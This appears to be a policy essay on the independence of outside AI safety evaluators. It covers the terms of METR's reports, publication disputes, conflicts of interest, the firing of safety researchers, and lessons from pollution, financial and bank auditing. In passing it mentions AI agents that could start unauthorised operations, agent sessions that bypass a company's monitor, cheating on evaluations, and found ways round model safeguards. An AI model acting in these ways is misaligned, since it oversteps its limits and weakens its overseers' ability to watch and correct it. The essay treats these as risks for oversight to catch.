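METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* candidly describes the pressures on its own independence as an evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them internally, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

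The companies had no right to approve the public text. METR considered this a meaningful improvement, because earlier arrangements had required it to submit some reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

Any participating company could also leave the exercise for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR agreed to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported METR's main claims were redacted without a note.

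Because companies could leave without public notice, the list of participants doesn't show whether an absent company, such as xAI, never joined or left halfway. A company could also have waited for its private report before deciding whether to stay, so the terms favoured participation by companies that expected to do well. All four named companies stayed, despite the unflattering conclusion that their agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations.

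METR also described how its need for good working relationships had affected its choices. This was one reason it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards.

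Leaving out claims that the evidence doesn't support is ordinary good practice. The reluctance to compare companies is a greater loss, because a buyer, regulator or prospective employee might want to know which of the four had the weakest monitoring, and a company that knew it would come last would have a reason to improve. METR probably could not have persuaded all four to take part on those terms, so it gave up some of the report's power to embarrass a company in exchange for evidence that no outsider had seen.

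### The dispute over publication

In September, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters, citing two anonymous people who knew about the talks, reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. One of the sources said that, to keep trade secrets from rivals, the companies were considering having their own employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

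Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

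These replies contradict less of the story than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed the approval right for new evaluators, which soon became the rule in the lowest of its three tiers. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over whole reports, but the power to redact confidential information can affect much of a report when so much of the evidence is confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Developers already use contracts of this kind with some evaluators.

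The proposed safeguards would have had drawbacks. An engineer is unlikely to describe a faulty monitor frankly while a colleague takes notes, and a rule against working for two companies at once would make each evaluator depend more on one host.

A later case shows that a company can withhold much of an evaluator's evidence without changing its conclusions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

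Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up the research would give other companies a roadmap and so increase the danger that worried METR. A report that warned of fast progress and explained how to achieve it would partly defeat its own purpose. However, the same argument would justify redacting most of the evidence in any study of how quickly a company's research is advancing. Readers have to take METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence on trust, and METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

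The case is a poor test of whether METR can publish bad news about Anthropic. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may well have welcomed the finding.

### Conditions that evaluators have proposed

Evaluators have tried to settle some of these questions in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard from autumn 2025, which METR staff helped write. Titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, it covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods and reach its own conclusions, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. It prohibits the developer from exercising "organizational or financial control over the evaluator"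 and calls for disclosure of many other ties. The evaluator publishes a completed checklist with its report, which is how SecureBio's short time with Astra became public.

SecureBio co-developed AEF-1, and its own principles go further. It publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer cannot present the findings out of context. It discloses which version of a model it tested, says publicly when it had too little access to judge a risk, and publishes corrections. It reserves the right to alter or refuse a test that could help someone cause harm.

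SecureBio's work at Anthropic shows the limits of such principles. Under the principles, SecureBio controls the analysis and wording of its public reports and can refuse to sign a sentence it disagrees with. But its place in Anthropic's first tier gives the company a veto over publication, so Anthropic could keep a report from the public without either of them breaking a promise.

The evaluators' public letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, came out six days after Amodei proposed embedding them. The AI Evaluator Forum published it with five conditions:

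1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to talk directly to the company's board. Redaction should be subject to a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
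4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and funding should continue even after such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and be able to talk to staff candidly and alone.

By October more than 200 researchers had signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, the 2024 Nobel laureate in physics. The signatories include staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, who would benefit from secure funding and better access, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. The letter is stricter than AEF-1 about commercial ties, and its fourth condition covers the developer's power to punish an evaluator later, which AEF-1 does not. The letter is not enforceable. Apollo and METR accepted narrower access than its fifth condition specifies when they signed with OpenAI two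 months later.

### Shared business and shared careers

The letter's first condition would have ruled out Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. The two companies have a joint business group, which dates from a partnership announced in December 2025, and NPR reports that their other work includes promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses. Their press releases announcing the evaluation in September 2026 did not mention the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic said that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that it was paying for the work itself because the work was important and urgent.

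Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold the company's equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might qualify as independent under this definition, since it is one of the largest consultancies in the world and could survive losing Anthropic's business. But a firm can have a strong interest in keeping a customer it doesn't depend on. Accenture earns money when companies trust Anthropic's tools, and its evaluators may find reasons not to trust them. Having a separate unit, Faculty, lead the work helps only if Faculty's managers aren't responsible for Accenture's wider relationship with Anthropic.

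Accenture's defenders could fairly reply that it has more staff and money than small nonprofits, and that some smaller evaluators depend on access far more than Accenture depends on one customer. These points support disclosing the tie and having a second evaluator examine the same questions, as the letter also recommends.

Investment from a developer's competitor can also affect an evaluator's independence. Goodfire, which is now working inside OpenAI, took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it. But the clause on control mentions only the developer under evaluation, so it would not stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. A competitor's influence would probably make findings harsher, which could mislead readers as badly as leniency. There is no public evidence that Anthropic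 has any control over Goodfire.

Conflicts of interest from evaluators' past or prospective jobs are harder to police. AEF-1's checklist records whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so a job that ended last month does not count. Medical and scientific journals generally cover a longer period, and *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one METR evaluator had discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment of the company's research speed, while the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He also pointed to Tom Cunningham, an economist who moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report. METR had announced his former job when it hired him, but the report's checklist did not mention it.

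Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the complaint to the whole Forum. He argues that many of its twelve members grew with funding from donors in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close links to AI safety, and that the same people recur on their boards and staff. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organisations he discusses, was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

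An evaluator's ties to a developer don't establish that any of its findings were wrong. Some people with such ties left a developer because they thought it reckless, and might be biased against it. Barring everyone with ties would worsen the shortage of expertise, but requiring disclosure over a longer period would take little effort. Medicine has a useful compromise between disclosure and exclusion. When two American heart associations write treatment guidelines, a panel member with a relevant commercial tie, including one to a competing manufacturer, may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a tester who was negotiating for a job with a developer could explain the evidence to colleagues and let them draw the conclusions.

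### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on people inside the company, but the conditions evaluators have proposed do little for those people. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

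Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October. Their letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute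 over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI answered the next day. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Balesni called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

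The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. OpenAI may hold records that it can't properly publish, and the three have an obvious interest in their own version. An independent reviewer, such as a board committee with its own lawyer, could compare the messages with the written policy. Either way, the remaining staff know that talking to METR came up, but they don't know exactly what was allowed. Balesni said that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

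In their letter, the evaluators ask for private conversations with staff and protection against retaliation, but the protection covers only the evaluators. A developer could honour it and still punish an engineer who helped them. Written rules on what employees may share with an evaluator, and a promise not to fire anyone for an honest mistake in answering its questions, would reduce this danger.

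### When it pays to soften a finding

A small model shows how these parts combine. An evaluator has an unwelcome finding and can either publish it in full or soften it. Let V be the value of the future access and business that the developer controls, and p the extra chance of losing them if the evaluator publishes in full. Let d be the chance that someone discovers the softening, and C the cost to the evaluator if they do, in lost donors, clients and reputation. Softening pays when

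p × V > d × C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator values its future access at $6 million and expects $4 million in fees, for a total of $10 million. Publishing a finding in full adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing both, an expected loss of $3 million. Softening the finding carries a 5% chance of discovery, which would cost the evaluator $20 million, an expected loss of $1 million. An evaluator that cared only about these losses would soften the finding.

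| Reform | What changes | Expected loss from publishing in full | Expected cost of softening | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $3 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Donors or a common fund pay; the developer still selects | V falls to $6 million | $1.8 million | $1 million | Yes |
| A fund pays and selects; the developer must admit its choice | V falls to $6 million, p to 5% | $0.3 million | $1 million | No |
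| Guaranteed access and fees for several years | p falls to 5% | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| A second evaluator examines the same evidence | d rises to 20% | $3 million | $4 million | No |
| A regulator can revoke the evaluator's licence | C rises to $50 million | $3 million | $2.5 million | Yes |

In this example, removing the developer's money is not enough, because the access alone is worth too much. The threat of losing a licence is not enough either while discovery remains unlikely. It would be enough if donors also paid the fees, because $2.5 million exceeds $1.8 million. The table leaves out the right to publish, which prevents the developer from cutting the finding itself but leaves all four terms roughly the same.

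An evaluator's other business with a developer can outweigh everything else. A consultancy that also sells the developer $50 million of services would have $60 million at stake (V) and an expected loss of $18 million. Even a revocable licence and a second evaluator together would raise the cost of softening its report only to $10 million, so ending the other business matters most for such a firm. A waiting period before staff can join the developer works in the same way, by reducing what the people who write the report stand to lose.

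The model also implies that evaluators are most likely to soften findings that few people would miss. Publishing an unflattering comparison between two companies might add only 5 points to the chance of losing access, an expected loss of $500,000, but few people would notice its absence or care much. If the chance of discovery were 1% and the cost $5 million, softening would cost an expected $50,000. Concealing a deadly flaw is riskier because an accident would bring an inquiry. With a 50% chance of discovery and a cost of $40 million, an evaluator would publish even if it were certain to lose the whole $10 million. METR's description of its own choices fits this pattern. It pushed back less on redactions and left out claims that it considered marginal, but it defended its main conclusions. METR's disclosure also makes later softening easier to detect, because readers now know where to look.

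Many evaluators would publish their findings out of conscience, even against their own interests. They may still soften a report for public-spirited reasons. METR and Redwood Research, for example, said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote about the Hugging Face break-in. People can also soften a finding without realising it, by giving a friendly company the benefit of the doubt. The threat of exposure does little to prevent this, because people don't fear being caught doing something they don't know they are doing. Guaranteed access and outside selection would still help, because they reduce the pressure on evaluators.

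### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie have made the most developed proposal for changing who selects and pays assessors. Developers would contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, to an AI Assessment Fund. For the largest companies in 2025, this would have been between $10 million and $50 million each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. Five such contributors would supply between $50 million and $250 million. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit with advice from industry and civil society, would set the assessors' qualifications, choose them and pay them.

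Koivula and Tlaie also propose that assessors who work with a single company rotate after a set period, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. In the model, rotation lowers V, because an evaluator that must leave next year has less future access to lose. Rotation also loses knowledge, since a new team must learn the company's systems from the beginning.

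Anthropic has said that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", though it pays Accenture itself. Pooling would not entirely remove developers' influence, because the proposal would begin with money from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, and no company would have to keep contributing. If five companies paid equal shares, one that disliked the fund's choice of assessor could threaten to withdraw 20% of the fund's income. Pooling would therefore reduce the pressure on any single evaluator but shift some of it to the people who run the fund. A levy set by law would address this by making contributions compulsory.

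Donations are the present alternative, but they also raise questions about independence. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Such a donor might never interfere, but readers of the evaluator's work can't take an undisclosed stake into account.

A fund can pay an evaluator but cannot make a developer grant the evaluator access. If the developer can reject any evaluator it dislikes, the fund can only nominate one, and the second row of the table applies instead of the third. The largest gain in the example comes from combining outside payment, outside selection and compulsory access, a combination no AI developer has accepted so far. Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat have tried a similar arrangement with pollution auditors.

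## What happens when the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor

Since 1996 the more polluting factories in Gujarat, in western India, have needed an outside pollution audit every year. The state's High Court created the scheme because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. A typical factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured the smoke and waste water, and sent its readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The court had foreseen the conflict of interest, so an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could bar a firm that filed false reports.

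These safeguards achieved little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the scheme, cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some auditors would sell a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

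### The Gujarat experiment

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system for two years, starting in 2009. Their sample was all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire private auditors. They picked about half at random for the new system and left the others under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the result. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spot, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, these back-checks also determined the auditors' pay. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

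Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges back-checked the factories, they found 59% over the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. The same firm could be lenient or truthful depending on its terms of work, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

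Most research on auditing examines only the audit reports, but this study also measured whether the factories polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own samples at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how much readings vary between factories.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the study, gives the reduction as 28%.

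The average combines very uneven responses. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and part of the measured gap comes from a few very high readings under the old system. Capping these readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reason to think the readings were genuine.

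Only the worst polluters cleaned up, because the others were unlikely to face severe penalties even if an audit was truthful. According to the regulator's own records, when its inspectors found a factory emitting up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

### Which part of the reform worked

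The experiment shows that the four changes together made auditors more truthful and factories cleaner. It can't separate their effects, because every factory in the new system received all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. With central payment but no random assignment, factories could still shop for a lenient auditor. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors unable to afford the measurements, and without checks, auditors could easily have kept a higher fee without taking the measurements.

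The study has weaker evidence on two of the parts. At the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, although it had been falling until then. The bonus is the most likely cause, but the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed at the same moment. Back-checks also seem to have worked on their own. When the colleges began checking factories under the old system, auditors who had just been checked reported more accurately at those factories. The study has no separate evidence on assignment or central payment, the two parts that reformers cite most.

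According to 3ie (2019), which supported the evaluation, Gujarat's regulator acted on the recommendations to assign auditors at random and pay them a predetermined fee. J-PAL reports that software has made the assignments across the state since March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per factory, and warned that the gains might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

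India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment of auditors a national rule. Its rules also forbid auditors to check their own earlier work, but leave fees to later guidelines. One clause still lists audits assigned by the company among an auditor's tasks, which seems to conflict with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

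### Company accounts after Enron

Gujarat's audit firms were small and obscure, so they had little reputation to protect. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Koivula and Tlaie blame the consulting fees, and say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. The case fits that explanation, but the audit fee alone gave Andersen a large reason to keep Enron happy.

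Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. The act moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board, though the company still pays the auditor. It also made the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

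The evidence for the ban on consulting is mixed. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. They found no clear link between corrections and auditors' fees for computer systems or internal audit work, two services that the act restricted. Corrections were more common where auditors had sold miscellaneous other services, and less common where they had sold tax advice. Auditors may learn things from tax work that improve the audit, or careful companies may buy more tax advice.

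Public inspection of auditors has clearer support. The PCAOB's new inspection regime reached companies at different times, depending on the end of their financial year, their auditor and the order of inspections. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used these differences to compare companies already under the regime with those not yet under it. Once oversight began, share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news, and trading around annual reports increased. Investors have less reason to trade on a profit figure they suspect is partly invented, so the stronger reaction suggests that they trusted the figures more.

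The study measures investors' trust, which can be misplaced, rather than the accuracy of the accounts. But it suggests that checking auditors can make them more credible even when their clients still pay them. PCAOB inspectors review an audit firm's files, whereas the colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again themselves, which is a much harder test to cheat.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but later began charging the borrowers instead. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the four-year gap as a natural test. Both agencies often rated the same bond, so they could use Moody's rating as a benchmark for S&P's.

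While investors paid S&P and borrowers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower grades than Moody's. Once S&P charged borrowers too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues found that the grades rose only for bonds where S&P had a stronger motive to please the borrower, because it could expect higher fees or the borrower was weak. A general change in S&P's methods in 1974 would probably have raised other grades as well. The comparison can't show which grades were right, since S&P may have been too harsh before.

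Defaults are a better test of accuracy. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but defaulted no less often. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to mislead or pressure the agency. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds.

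Charging investors instead of issuers for credit ratings would not remove the bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules often let an institution hold less capital against a highly rated bond, so an investor who wants a high yield also benefits from a generous grade. The same could happen in AI if insurers or business customers paid for evaluations, because a customer that has built its products on a model may not want to hear that the model is unsafe.

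### Factory audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met a respected standard for working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of the workers.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The study compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, could not explain the results. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid (about 5.9 instead of 6.5).

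That is much less distortion than in Gujarat. The brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid still had little control over the auditor's next job. This suggests that choosing the auditor matters more than paying, though the two studies measured different things and neither tested the idea directly. The factory study also had no back-checks, so it shows that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, but not how many they missed when the brand paid.

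Money was only one influence on the auditors. Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before, perhaps because that person looked for the same problems again or had become friendly with the managers. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses would report about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. That difference is larger than the one made by who paid for the audit.

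Reported violations also fell with each repeat visit. A factory's second audit found about 0.9 fewer than its first, and its fourth found 2.8 fewer. The data can't show whether the factories became safer or their managers learned what to hide. Similarly, a developer whose evaluation results improve every year may have fixed its safeguards or only learned what evaluators test.

### Bank examiners inside the bank

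An overseer can drift towards a company's outlook even if the company does not pay it. The resident bank examiners to whom Anthropic compared METR's embedded team are an example. A bank cannot dismiss these examiners and must by law give them information, which puts them in a stronger position on both points than any evaluator at an AI company.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School, what its supervisors had missed. Beim and eight of the bank's senior officials produced a confidential report, which a commission investigating the crisis later published. The report found that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and pursued problems less forcefully as a result. According to Bloomberg News, examiners working inside banks relied on good relationships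 and often believed that a "non-confrontational style" helped. One supervisor described his own experience as regulatory capture, according to Common Dreams (2014).

Five years later, in *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), Beim told a Senate committee that capture has a strong form, in which a regulator supplies benefits that companies want, and a weak form, in which it enforces the rules timidly. He had found a great deal of the weak form and no evidence that officials put banks' interests above the public's. He gave several causes, including that officials got ahead by agreeing with their superiors and that, he believed, able mid-career regulators all had some hope of a better-paid job at a bank.

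The cause most relevant to AI is that banks understood their own business better than the examiners did. In 1979 Beim began building a business in swaps, a new kind of financial contract, at Bankers Trust. About a year later the New York Fed sent a team to learn about swaps, but after several hours of explanation the team still had only an elementary understanding. Beim said that a regulator can demand documents but needs cooperation to find out what they mean, and that confrontation usually produces "the facts but not more". Embedded evaluators depend on the same kind of help when they ask an engineer to explain an unfamiliar training run.

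Beim proposed hiring more independent-minded staff, rewarding disagreement and barring regulators from industry jobs for three years after they leave. His report is candid, but it relies on what officials said about themselves after a disaster, so it cannot show how much deference changed any decision.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) used better data. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a schedule the banks do not control, so the researchers could compare the grades that both gave the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. Where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid. State supervisors' leniency was linked to greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to having fewer resources.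 The study found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks, which weakens Beim's case for a long ban.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) suggests that examiners can reduce risk despite the deference Beim described. The study uses the fact that the Federal Reserve's supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each of its regional districts, so a bank can get more attention than a similar bank elsewhere because its neighbours are smaller. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when their industry did badly, without growing more slowly or earning less. However, the researchers worked at the New York Fed and so had an interest in the answer, and ranking high in a district may bring a bank other advantages.

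### What carries over to AI

The main lesson for AI is that auditors respond to the terms on which they work. Professional rules did not stop bad terms from influencing auditors in Gujarat or at Enron. The Gujarat remedy relied on a regulator that could measure pollution, choose from many auditors and punish the violations they found, so how well it would work for AI depends on whether similar conditions hold there.

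A college could repeat a dust measurement ten days later and expect a similar answer. Some AI findings can be checked the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, a second team could put a few hundred new requests of the same kind to the same version, and chance would not explain a result of 66%. A back-check could also count how many agent sessions reach a company's monitor. Other findings have no agreed method of measurement. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating, so a back-check that gave a different number would not have shown that the evaluator was dishonest. An accuracy bonus would be harmful for such findings, because it would reward evaluators for agreeing with each other. Judgements about whether a risk is acceptable are even harder to check.

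Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, but few AI evaluators could assess a particular danger at a leading developer. If only two can do the work, random assignment gives the developer an even chance of getting the one it prefers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. They add that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, though recent American history shows that this incentive is not enough without oversight.

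The banking system of alternating supervisors could work with just two AI evaluators taking turns at each developer. A lasting difference between their findings would suggest that one was too lenient or too harsh. Five developers, each evaluated once a year, would produce 25 reports in five years, so only a large difference would stand out from real changes in the companies. Having both evaluators examine the same model at the same time would give a faster answer, at twice the cost.

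The pooled funds that reformers propose for AI would copy Gujarat's central payment and its outside choice of auditor. The Gujarat experiment can't show that these two changes would be enough without back-checks, and the studies of company accounts suggest that checking the auditors matters in its own right. A fund could spend part of its budget repeating a random sample of its evaluators' tests, which would be cheap for tests of refusal rates but expensive for trials with human volunteers.

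The largest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI evaluation is the regulator. After the audits became truthful, the factories that cut their pollution were those the regulator was likely to shut down or cut off from utilities. Factories only slightly over the limit also had truthful audits, but they faced little risk of a severe penalty and showed no clear improvement. Most AI evaluators report to a developer or the public, and no regulator is obliged to act on their findings. A developer whose safeguards fall a little short of its promises is in much the same position as the factories slightly over the limit, unless something other than a regulator gives it a strong reason to fix the shortfall.

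## How an evaluator without power over a developer can change what it does

Third-party evaluators can influence an AI developer's decisions, but they don't control the developer, which still makes those decisions itself. Control would mean being able to block a release, order a change or impose a penalty. Gujarat's regulator had this kind of power over factories, which it could close or cut off from electricity.

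The Trump administration used its power over a developer on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A day later Anthropic suspended both for every user, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had examined the same models before their launch. In an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways round their safeguards, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models regardless. Anthropic may have fixed some of the weaknesses first, but the decision to launch was its own.

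### Persuading people inside the company

The simplest thing an evaluator can do is tell the developer's staff something they did not know. At the invented company with the weak monitor, an engineer who learns that 3,000 sessions a week bypass it may be able to connect the missing tool in an afternoon. This works when the company would have wanted the repair anyway and hears about the problem while it is still easy to fix. The UK institute was once well placed to do this at Anthropic. By September 2025 the company was giving government researchers systems at several stages of development, unreleased configurations and early safeguards to attack, and their findings informed changes to its defences (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

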